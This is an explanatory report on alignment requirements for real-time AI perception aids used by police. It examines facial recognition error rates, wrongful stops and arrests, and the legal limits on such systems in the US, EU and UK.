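# Alignment requirements for AI systems that inform police officers in real time

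## What these systems do and where they are used

A perception aid is an AI system that adds an identification, a threat cue or guidance to what a police officer sees or hears while on duty. The officer may receive its output through glasses, a phone, an earpiece or a body camera. By February 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chinese cops are wearing glasses that can recognize faces* (2018), police at Zhengzhou railway station in China had tested an early example, glasses whose camera fed a handheld device that searched 10,000 pictures of suspects in about a tenth of a second. Police forces in several countries now use, test or plan such aids.

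An identification attaches a name or a record to a person, a vehicle or a document. Delhi Police announced glasses that do this for India's Republic Day parade in January 2026. A senior officer explained in Firstpost's *Delhi Police to deploy AI-enabled smart glasses with facial recognition* (2026) that a green box around a face would mean no criminal involvement and a red box would mean a criminal record. A threat cue is any output, such as a score, a flag or a weapon alert, suggesting that a person may be armed or dangerous. The Delhi glasses also have a thermal camera that police say helps officers spot concealed weapons, and a warning from it would be a threat cue. Guidance is advice on what the officer should say or do. For example, a voice in the earpiece might propose stepping back from an agitated man and repeating the request in simpler words. An officer can check a name against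 a document and a weapon alert against what is in the person's hand, but nobody can find out how an encounter would have gone without the advice.

### From camera to action

Suppose an officer wearing camera glasses stands on a crowded station concourse and a man walks past eight metres away. The first errors arise when the camera records him, because he is moving, the light is behind him, and his cap hides his forehead. Detection software then marks the part of the frame that contains a face. It can miss him or mark a face on a poster. Similarly, a weapon detector can mistake a phone for a handgun.

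Next the software turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates on the watchlist, the set of stored faces it searches. Errors in the watchlist can mislead an officer even when the camera works well. Republic World (2026) reported that the Delhi list held about 65,000 criminals, proclaimed offenders and suspects. In a list of that size, some entries may carry the wrong name or a warrant that a court has since cancelled, and some photographs will be old. The Delhi officer said that the glasses could match a picture taken 20 years ago, but cited no test. When the software checks vehicle records, one misread character on a plate can attach a stranger's history to the driver. Aliyeva (2025) reported in *China traffic police get AI glasses to check vehicles* that traffic police in the Chinese city of Changsha have glasses that show a vehicle's registration,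 inspections and violations within one or two seconds, and that the developers put the accuracy of plate recognition at over 99 percent. At exactly 99 percent, an officer who checked 300 plates in a shift would get about three wrong readings.

Each face comparison yields a similarity score, which is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Some entry on the list always scores highest, even when the person in the image is not on it, and a brother or look-alike may score higher than a poor photograph of the right person. An alert is a message telling someone that a face, object or behaviour has scored above a set threshold. People choose the threshold or leave the vendor's default in place. Setting it too low can lead officers to stop people who are not on the list, while setting it too high can cause the system to miss people who are. A system can also abstain, giving no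 answer when the image or other evidence is too weak.

The message condenses all of this into something an officer can read at a glance, and much can be lost. Delhi's green box signals "no criminal involvement", but the software has established only that no stored face scored above the threshold, which can also happen when a wanted man turns his head. In a moving crowd, a box that appears a second late may mark the wrong person. Visual cues also steer attention. *Augmented Reality User Interfaces for First Responders* (Argo, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviews 90 papers on displays that lay graphics over an emergency worker's view. In one experiment it describes, a line leading from the user to an object cut search time by 5 seconds and improved accuracy by 12 percent. A line leading to the wrong person would presumably steer attention just as effectively.

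The officer makes the last check before acting, often with the least time of anyone in the process. Even a correct match can lead to error, because a red box does not distinguish a criminal record from a warrant. A wrong match is worse because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

### Counting right and wrong matches

A small example shows how the usual measures relate to one another. Suppose 10,010 people walk past a camera in a day and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags 9 of the 10, so its true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of watchlisted people seen by the camera whom it correctly identifies, is 90 percent. It also wrongly matches 10 of the other 10,000 people to someone on the list, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of people not on the watchlist whom it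 wrongly matches, is 0.1 percent. Officers receive 19 alerts, of which 9 are correct, so precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 47 percent.

With a higher threshold, the system might flag 8 of the 10 wanted people and only 1 of the others. Precision would rise to 89 percent, but the system would miss one more wanted person. Precision also depends on who is in the crowd, which no manufacturer controls. If only one wanted person passes, the same software at the original threshold still produces about ten wrong alerts and at most one right one, so precision falls to 9 percent or less.

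A single "accuracy" figure is therefore of little use to a buyer. Police in Tianjin use smart glasses on patrol, and an officer there put their recognition accuracy at 99.5 percent, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), which did not describe a test. If the officer meant an FPIR of 0.5 percent, the crowd in the example would generate 50 wrong alerts. The number of wrong alerts is unknown if 99.5 percent was the TPIR. The figure may also refer to number plates rather than faces. The early results from Zhengzhou are incomplete too. Police caught seven wanted people and 26 travelling on fake ID, according to Chinese press coverage cited by MIT Technology Review, but judging accuracy would also require the number of travellers scanned and the number wrongly stopped.

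### Live, officer-initiated and retrospective searches

Live facial recognition compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist in real time. Almost no one it scans is on the list, so even a tiny false positive identification rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

In officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer starts the search by photographing one person. The picture is usually better and there are far fewer searches, but the officer has already singled somebody out, and the database may be very large. Mobile Fortify, the phone app that US immigration agents use, searches several government databases, one of which holds more than 270 million biometric records, according to *DHS wants to build AI smart glasses using the facial recognition tech* (Gioino, 2026). If the match threshold stays the same, a larger database makes it more likely that a look-alike will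 score above it.

Investigators use retrospective facial recognition after an event to identify an unknown person from a stored image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The person is not in front of an officer during the search, and investigators have time to look for other evidence. Retrospective facial recognition does not meet the definition of a perception aid, but its failures show how people respond to a plausible wrong match even when they are not in a hurry.

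The same smart glasses can run facial recognition on everyone in view or only on command, so a buyer who specifies only "smart glasses with facial recognition" leaves that choice to someone else.

### What alignment means here

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to behave as people intend. This is difficult for a perception aid, first because the people involved want different things. The officer wants early warning of danger and few distractions. The police force wants arrests that stand up in court. The manufacturer wants sales, and frequent alerts make a demonstration livelier. The person being scanned doesn't want to be stopped by mistake and may object to being scanned at all.

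An agency and its own officers can disagree about using these systems. Gioino reported in May 2026 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents in at least six states had worn Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses during operations. In August, an official memo warned ICE agents that they could not wear Meta glasses while working, according to Bell (2026).

An alignment requirement is a testable statement of how the system must behave so that it serves lawful policing and the people it observes, including when it is unsure or wrong. A system that simply does what its wearer wants is not aligned in this sense. "The system shall wrongly match no more than 1 in 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist, by night as well as by day" is an alignment requirement, and so is "When a face is too blurred to compare, the display shall show neither a name nor a colour." "The system shall be accurate"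 is not, because no test could settle whether a system meets it. An officer may act on an output within seconds, long before a supervisor or a court could correct it, so the requirements have to cover how the system behaves at the moment of an error as well as its average performance over a year.

### What exists in late 2026

Phone apps and Chinese police glasses have the clearest record of daily use. In June, Anderson (2026) found that some local police in the United States have access to an ICE facial recognition app, in addition to the federal agents who have Mobile Fortify (*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). Cox (2026) reports that ICE plans to give access to potentially more than a thousand agencies (*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*).

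Officers in Tianjin wear the glasses for traffic work, street patrols and searches for missing people. Much of what the software recognises is objects, signs and number plates, but the glasses can also verify a person's identity, according to an article on the website BCCCI. Officers in Jinyun county use similar glasses for vehicle inspections, the World Internet Conference reported, and officers in Chengdu use them alongside robots and drones. These accounts come from police and developers, and they show that the devices are in use but not how often they are wrong.

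Axon, the American maker of Tasers and of many police body cameras, offers a voice assistant that looks up information and translates speech. Its Axon Vision product analyses live camera feeds for possible incidents. According to *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026), the alerts go to staff in emergency call centres and police control rooms, who can look at nearby cameras before deciding how to respond. These staff can therefore catch a false alarm before it reaches officers on the street.

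On October 24, 2026, Axon (2026) announced a new camera, Body 5, and a group of features called Guardian, with release dates still to come. One Guardian feature, Escalation Detection, looks for signs of conflict while a body camera is recording. Its alert goes to the company's control-room software, where a person watches the live video and decides whether to send help. Another feature, Approach Alert, notifies the officer directly through the in-car display and the body camera when the door of a stopped vehicle opens. The extra reviewer is appropriate for Escalation Detection because "potential conflict" is a judgement about people, whereas an officer can confirm at a glance that a door has opened. The Pro version of the camera adds a lens for scanning driving licences, which lets an officer check for warrants without walking back to the car.

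The features in that announcement do not include face matching. Axon kept it off its body cameras in 2019 but has since taken part in a trial of it with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The company says the Pro model will gain new AI capabilities as they become available. A police force could therefore approve a camera for one purpose and later find that an update has added another. This is a good reason to write requirements for each function and to test again when the functions change.

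Two Florida sheriff's offices, in Broward and Okeechobee counties, have also bought consumer smart glasses made by Meta (DeLuca, 2026, *Florida cops are quietly using Meta smart glasses*). Privacy advocates there worry that officers could record people without their noticing. Glasses that record become a perception aid only when software sends a name or a warning back to the wearer.

Other projects are still mostly plans. In September, Burt (2026) reported in *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras* that South Africa's State Information Technology Agency is looking for a supplier of body and dashboard cameras with facial recognition for the national police. The police have no confirmed date for any body cameras, and the agency had to advertise the tender again after an earlier setback, according to Briefly's *SAPS Body-Worn Camera Rollout Stalled as SITA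 Forced to Re-advertise Bid*.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of ICE, has the most closely watched plan. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the department's research directorate proposes an "operational prototype" of smart glasses for the biometric identification of people in the country illegally. Biometric Update's *ICE smart glasses plan points to broader DHS push* puts the programme at $7.5 million, which also covers data analysis, automated systems and other hardware. 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses* quotes a DHS official as saying the glasses would "supplement" Mobile Fortify, the existing phone app. The target date is September 2027. However, Gioino reported that a DHS spokesperson said "no federal funds have been committed for any form of smart glasses", and no later change in the plan appears to have become public.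 People can see an agent hold up a phone to scan them with the existing app, but glasses would largely remove that signal.

As of December 2026, no police force appears to have published field results for a full visual overlay, a display that marks people in the officer's view with an identity or a threat cue. Delhi's glasses fit this description, but the coverage of them predates the parade. Research prototypes do not supply such results either. Argo and colleagues reviewed 90 papers, 45 of which concern law enforcement. They class 80 of the 90 as "field" systems, but that label refers to where a system is meant to operate, and some were only concepts or simulations.

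One of the better-tested prototypes is DARLENE, a police headset that draws a shaded box around a person or object and adds a label and a confidence level. In an experiment, it improved users' awareness of their surroundings under stress without adding to their perceived workload. The experiment did not measure what happens to people the headset labels wrongly, so evidence on that has to come from related systems: fixed cameras, phone searches, retrospective matches and police risk scores.

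## How wrong matches have led to stops and arrests

Live cameras, phone apps and retrospective searches have all matched people to the wrong record, and officers have stopped, detained or jailed some of them. In each of the main cases below, evidence against the match existed at the time in a police file, a second scan or the person's own bank records, but officers either looked at it late or did not act on it.

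### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On February 23, 2024, Shaun Thompson, who volunteers on street patrols that try to keep young Londoners out of gangs, walked past police cameras near London Bridge. The live facial recognition system wrongly matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest. According to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the warrant was for breach of bail, following an allegation that the brother had seriously injured Thompson.

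The software was working as designed. The brothers look alike, and their similarity score was above the threshold that the Metropolitan Police used at the time. Raising the threshold would probably be less effective at preventing wrong matches between close relatives than between people who look alike by chance.

When an alert occurs in London, officers compare the camera image with the watchlist image before deciding whether to stop someone. This human check partly worked in Thompson's case, because officers doubted that he was the wanted man, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. They let him go after he had shown them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone and they had looked at what the Police National Computer held about his brother. He says the experience left him angry, distressed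 and afraid of another wrong match.

In December 2024 the police agreed to pay him a settlement, and he withdrew his claim about the stop. He and another claimant went on to challenge the policy the force had adopted that September, but the court upheld the policy, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026).

Once the officers had doubts, they should have ended the stop or at least checked the computer record first. Instead they left Thompson to resolve those doubts. He happened to have a passport photograph with him. Without it, he might have had to choose between giving his fingerprints and being arrested because he looked like his brother.

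Two requirements could have interrupted this sequence of events. The first is "With every alert, the system shall show any recorded details that could rule the person out, including close relatives of similar age." The police already knew that one brother had allegedly assaulted the other, so a link between the two men was available in principle. The second is "When the reviewing officer marks a match as doubtful, the alert shall close unless the officer records a reason for suspicion other than the face." A police force can test both requirements by having pairs of siblings walk past the camera and counting how many doubtful alerts still end in a stop.

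### Mobile Fortify and the woman with two wrong matches

An immigration agent using Mobile Fortify picks one person and photographs them. ICE's deportation officers were told in an internal email to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects documents on US immigration policy. The app searches by face first. If it finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints with the phone and search with those.

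404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes user manuals in which a successful search returns a name along with a date of birth, a nationality, an "alien number" that identifies the person in immigration files, and whether an immigration judge has ordered deportation. If the match is wrong, these details all belong to someone else. They may still make the result more convincing, because a full record makes the inquiry look finished.

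According to the manuals, the app can search 200 million images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. The two figures may count different things, and a single search may not cover every image. The collection is enormous by either count, and a larger collection can produce many more wrong matches. In tests of the London system that Holgate and Farbey cite, the false positive identification rate rose about tenfold, from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 6,000, when the watchlist grew from 1,000 people to 10,000.

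Nobody can scale those results up to Mobile Fortify without knowing its threshold, but a hypothetical rate shows how wrong matches increase with the size of the database. Suppose one stranger in 100 million looks enough like the person in the photograph to score above the threshold. A search of 200 million faces would then return two wrong people on average, and a search of 1.2 billion would return twelve, even if the person in the photograph was not in the database.

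ICE and its officers have contradicted each other about how reliable the agency's facial recognition app is. ICE told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. But testimony in a federal court in Oregon showed that an image search could offer only a possible match and that certainty would require fingerprinting.

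That testimony came from the case of a woman known in court as M-J-M-A-, whom agents detained in Woodburn, Oregon, on October 30, 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes how the operation began. Another app, Elite, mapped people who had some past contact with the immigration system, and an officer testified that its leads were generally not accurate. Agents at an apartment complex watched a man get into a white van, ran the number plate and found that the registered owner was on a list of targets. They followed the van without confirming who was driving.

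During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face in Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure whether it was her. When the officer tried a second photograph, the app returned somebody else. 404 Media, which had earlier obtained testimony from a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) official, reported that both names were wrong.

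The system had returned two different identities for two pictures of the same woman, so the officer had clear warning that at least one was wrong. Agents took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day. ICE released her within days, after her lawyers went to court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

The stop began with a map and a number plate, so the wrong matches do not explain it. A correct match would not have made the arrest lawful either. Under US immigration law, an officer who arrests someone without a warrant needs reason to believe that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained, and a face search provides no evidence of that. In February 2026 the judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that agents in Oregon had a pattern of skipping this assessment and ordered them to make it before each such arrest. The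 government appealed in April. Pressure to make more arrests may also have played a part, as another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight a day.

An obvious requirement for the app is: "If two images of the same person return different records, the app shall show no identity and no immigration status." Testers can check this cheaply by photographing a few hundred volunteers several times each, outdoors and in poor light, and counting the contradictions. Agreement between two scans would not prove a match correct, because the same look-alike can come up twice, so a second requirement is needed: "The app shall not show a nationality or a deportation order until a fingerprint or a document has confirmed the person's identity."

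#### How the app went into use

The approval process gave nobody a strong reason to look for such failures. DHS's AI inventory lists Mobile Fortify as operational since May 20, 2025, but lists both the testing due before deployment and the impact assessment as "in-progress". CBP owns and runs the matching models, with the Japanese company NEC as a vendor. According to the inventory, ICE did not train, test or evaluate those models.

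CBP had previously used face matching mainly at ports of entry, where travellers usually stand still, face the camera and carry a passport. None of these conditions holds when an ICE agent scans someone in a car park at dawn, so good results at an airport would have been weak evidence that the app works for ICE. ICE was the agency best placed to test it on the street.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and its allies drew attention to a preliminary privacy form that officials had completed for the app. According to EPIC (2025), the form called for a full privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing documents were sufficient. One of those documents assessed an enforcement database. Such an assessment can cover who may read a record and how long the agency keeps it, but not how often the app attaches a record to the wrong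 person.

A buyer can close this gap by requiring the agency that will use the system to test it under the conditions its officers will work in before any of them use it on the public. The same requirement should apply to the local police forces that are gaining access to ICE's technology.

### Arrests after retrospective searches

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Fargo police ran facial recognition software on the surveillance video, which led them to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. According to charging documents cited in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, police used the software to identify her.

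A detective checked the result by comparing the woman in the video with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence photograph, according to Ground News' *AI Error Jails Innocent Grandmother for Months in North Dakota Fraud Case*. This comparison could have cleared Lipps if the faces had plainly differed, but it could do little to confirm her guilt. The software had picked her out of a large collection because she resembled the woman in the video, so more photographs of her were bound to show the resemblance too, whether or not she was guilty.

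On July 14, 2025, US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to her account in WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). She remained in custody in Tennessee until the end of October, when officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer there, Jay Greenwood, obtained bank records showing that she was buying things in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, when the frauds took place.

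The police did not interview her until then, according to Gall (2026), who credits the original reporting to Matt Henson of the North Dakota broadcaster WDAY. The case against her ended five days after the interview. She had spent more than five months in jail and had no way of getting home when she was released.

Fargo's interim police chief, Travis Stefonowicz, told A&E that "our initial investigation could have been more complete" and that the department had since adopted a formal facial recognition policy. In September 2026, Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

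Fargo lacked this requirement: "Before a match can support a request for an arrest warrant, the investigator shall record at least one fact, not derived from the person's appearance, that connects them to the crime." Travel records, phone location or a link to the stolen money would count, but another photograph would not. The search software can enforce the rule by blocking the report for the case file until the investigator enters such a fact, and an auditor can sample the entries to check whether they are genuine.

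A police detective from Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud in 2024. Osorio's lawyers say that department policy at the time allowed officers to use facial recognition for leads but not to establish a suspect's identity, and they allege that the detective relied on it alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

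In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also held that the detective did not have automatic immunity at this stage. The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

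In June 2026, a Florida man sued several law enforcement agencies over an arrest that he blames on a false match (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026).

Counts of such arrests in the United States differ. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* called Lipps at least the ninth American to be arrested this way. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, which covered the Florida lawsuit, put the number at over a dozen in recent years. A few new cases would not easily explain the gap, so the two outlets probably used different lists or different criteria. "More than a dozen" is the better figure to quote, as long as it is presented as a minimum.

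### What a list of cases cannot show

People learn about these errors only when someone can expose them. Lipps had made card payments that recorded a time and place, and Osorio could show that he was somewhere else. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, was observing the cameras when officers stopped Thompson. An innocent person who was alone at the time and has no such records might never be able to refute a match. Some defendants may not know that software picked them out. Exposure can also be slow. The reports about Lipps appeared about eight months after her arrest.

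The type of crime also affects which cases come to light. Bank fraud produces a clear picture of a face and an exact time for the offence, which makes a search easy to run and an alibi easy to check. A list made up mostly of fraud cases would therefore not show that facial recognition fails more often in fraud investigations.

Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate, because the number of searches is missing. Twelve wrongful arrests would be 1 in 1,000 if matches had led to 12,000 arrests, and 1 in 100,000 if they had led to 1.2 million. A list of arrests also leaves out wanted people whom the software failed to recognise, and stops that end without an arrest, such as Thompson's. Leaving out these stops is a serious omission for perception aids, because the most common harm from a wrong alert is likely to be a tense stop lasting a few minutes.

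Retrospective cases are also an imperfect guide to live alerts. A retrospective search may cover a collection far larger than a watchlist, and the investigator has days to think. With a live alert the officer has only seconds, but the person is there and can answer questions or produce a document. Thompson could clear up the mistake on the street, whereas Lipps had to wait months for an interview. However, an officer who believes he is facing a violent offender may use force before anyone has time to explain. An error rate from one setting should not be applied to the other, but officers in both can make the same reasoning error of treating a resemblance as independent evidence of identity.

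### Testing the police reply

Police forces reply that correct matches help them catch many wanted people, and that the occasional wrong match does little harm because officers treat it as a lead. The Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the High Court's ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety", Twickenham Nub News reported.

London's figures support the first half of the reply. A statistician at Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, in which the cameras scanned about 1.7 million faces. The average watchlist had 15,537 people on it, and the average deployment identified 0.06 percent of them. That is about nine people per deployment, or roughly 1,200 in all. An identification may not lead to an arrest or a conviction, but these numbers are still substantial.

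Holgate and Farbey report one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January 1 and September 10, 2024, the period that includes Thompson's stop. False alerts made up 2.1 percent of all alerts in that period. In the rest of the year, after the force had raised its threshold, the system produced 453 alerts, none of them false.

A run of 453 alerts without an error is still reasonably compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.7 percent, or 1 false alert in 150. This estimate comes from a standard rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials. Errors did return, with 12 false alerts between January 1 and October 10, 2025. Four led to no police contact with the person. Officers engaged with the other eight people, about one every five weeks.

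High precision is a good reason to use a system, but it does not resolve Thompson's complaint, because a force can be right 98 times in 100 and still treat the other two people badly. Arrest totals measure the benefit of correct matches, while the harm of a wrong match depends on what officers do before they discover the mistake. Benefit and harm therefore need separate requirements, and meeting one should not excuse failing the other.

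The cases give little support to the claim that a match is only a lead. Florence had adopted that position as policy, but if Osorio's account is right, it did not stop the detective. Fargo wrote a formal policy only after Lipps had been jailed. ICE told lawmakers nearly the opposite, that its app's result was definitive. The London officers treated the alert as uncertain but still threatened to arrest a man when he would not help them resolve it. Automation bias cannot fully explain their conduct, because they had already recognized that the system might be wrong.

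"Only a lead" therefore needs a checkable definition. For a live system, it could mean that an alert allows an officer to compare the two pictures again and speak to the person, but not to detain them, demand fingerprints or threaten arrest without further grounds. The force can then review every false alert from the past year and record what the officer did next. A single threat of arrest based only on the match would show that officers were treating the alert as more than a lead.

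## Deciding which outputs to allow

A police force should approve a perception aid's outputs one at a time. It may have good reason to let the device alert officers to a missing child, for example, and equally good reason to stop it from telling them that a stranger is dangerous. The force should define each output by its message, its recipient and the list or model it is based on, and keep unapproved functions off.

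### Four questions for each output

Whoever proposes an output should first be able to say what lawful decision it informs, by finishing the sentence "On receiving this, the officer may ..." and naming the legal power involved. Even correct identifications can fail this test. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching civil orders or notification rules. Being on the register does not by itself bar anyone from a carnival, so the proposer would have to explain what officers could lawfully do about the other 79.

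A force should next work out whether the officer can check the output before acting on it. The check has to use evidence other than the output, such as a document, an answer to a question or a clear view of someone's hands. It also has to fit the time available, which the force can measure in training exercises. If a records check takes 40 seconds and officers in the exercise act within 10 seconds, they will not make the check on the street.

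The next step is to estimate how much harm a wrong output could do to the officer, the person it concerns and anyone nearby. This can range from a mistake that an apology can repair to a shooting that can't be undone. If a wrong alert does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, more than nine in ten alerts must be correct for the output to do more good than harm. Nobody can measure that ratio exactly, but writing down a figure lets the people who approve the system see where they disagree.

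The final step is to compare the output with its alternatives. One is to send it first to a reviewer in a control room, who has a large screen and access to records and is not dealing with someone face to face. But the reviewer sees only what the camera sees, and the delay may make the message useless. The other alternative is to have no system, in which case officers would continue to study photographs at briefings, radio for records checks and use their own judgement.

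A police force should refuse any output that informs no lawful decision. If an output does inform one but the officer cannot check it in time, the force should send it to a remote reviewer who can. If neither can check it and an error could get someone hurt, the force should refuse it, however well it performs in tests.

### The legal limits in December 2026

#### United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that point to a crime. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), frisking the person also requires reason to believe they are armed and dangerous. An arrest requires probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect has committed a crime. Courts have not set a percentage for either standard, so no similarity score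 automatically meets either.

The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on live face matches, but three of its older decisions are a useful guide. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), it allowed an officer to stop a car because the registered owner had a revoked licence and was probably driving. The stop would not have been justified if the officer had seen that the driver was clearly someone else. By the same reasoning, an officer who sees that a face match is wrong should lose any grounds that came from it.

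*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) concerned an anonymous tip that a young man at a bus stop had a gun. The tip described him correctly, but the court held that it did not justify a frisk because a tip must also be reliable about the crime. An unexplained "dangerous" flag has a similar weakness, even when the software identifies the right person.

In *Hill v. California* (1971), police arrested the wrong man, and the court held the arrest lawful because they had probable cause to arrest someone else and reasonably mistook him for that person. Police can therefore lawfully stop the wrong person, so alignment requirements need to be stricter than the constitutional minimum. Not every mistake is excusable, however, and the federal judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case ruled that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest.

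State and city rules may be stricter. Several states and dozens of cities have tried to restrict police facial recognition, while the Trump administration is trying to block or discourage state regulation of AI, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*.

#### European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police may use it where strictly necessary to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, or to look for a suspect in a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

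Even then, the member state must have passed a law that permits the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally authorise it in advance. In an urgent case, police can start and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It plainly covers glasses that compare every passing face with a watchlist. The Act treats photographing one person during an identity check differently. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, preserve identity checks that officers make in the person's presence under existing law.

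Article 5 matters for threat cues because it also bans using AI to predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement where it would be disproportionate. According to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the officer using the system can be one of the two, and automatic logs may be enough to record both checks.

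The two-person rule is not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for the relevant high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A force using live identification under an exception today therefore needs authorisation but does not yet have to follow the rule. It would be sensible for forces to adopt it early and to have at least one of the two people check something other than the face, such as height, age or known relatives.

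#### United Kingdom

Britain has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. On November 4, 2026, the government announced it would introduce one, along with a legal code of practice. Police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area, and independent testers would have to check it for bias. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office also promises a single oversight body with powers to enforce standards. In extreme cases, that body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

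None of this is law yet. As of November 17, the government had not put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), and it does not appear to have done so since. The commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a technology works. He expects facial recognition to spread to body-worn video.

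Ministers told the UK Parliament in December 2025 that they were consulting on whether the planned law should cover object recognition and "inferential" tools, which draw conclusions about a person. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, argued that the framework should cover any police tool that infers information about people or profiles them. If the final law leaves such tools out, software that labels someone dangerous could face looser rules than software that identifies them.

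### What the High Court decided

On April 21, 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition in London. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, whom police had stopped after a wrong match, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. That would mean any interference with privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly lacked a proper basis in law under the European Convention on Human Rights.

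The judges found the policy clear enough. It allows deployments at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, and where specific intelligence places a wanted person at a location. It also sets rules on who may go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because that force's policy lacked such limits on people and places.

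The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition is unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate. They also brought no claim under the equality duty that binds public bodies. William Page, a legal scholar writing for Inforrm, points out that the court therefore never considered whether the police needed to use the technology. The court also declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras, calling this speculation. A force that cites the judgment as proof that its system is fair or effective overstates what the judges decided.

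The ruling gives even less support to glasses and body cameras. In upholding the policy, the judges relied on its chain of command, which they contrasted with the "hunch" of an individual officer. Officer-initiated searches depend on individual judgment, so they need their own written limits, such as a list of circumstances that justify a scan and a requirement to record the reason for each one. In London, 100 officers are already trialling handheld facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which objects that officers can scan people without consent.

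Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reported Carlo's statement that she and Thompson planned to appeal. Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. By early December there was no public report that a court had given permission to appeal or held a hearing, and the judgment stands for now.

### Applying the questions to four outputs

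#### A missing child alert

An officer doesn't need to suspect a crime to ask a child's name and whether they are all right, so the alert informs a lawful decision. The officer can usually check the alert quickly by asking the child or having the control room call the family. The search also fits one of the EU's exceptions, although police there would still need a national law and authorisation.

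A mistaken alert about a missing child may do the most harm to the adult who is with the child. Officers could treat a father as a kidnapper because his daughter resembles a missing girl. An old photograph makes this more likely, since children's faces change quickly. The alert should therefore include the date of the photograph and should not describe the adult.

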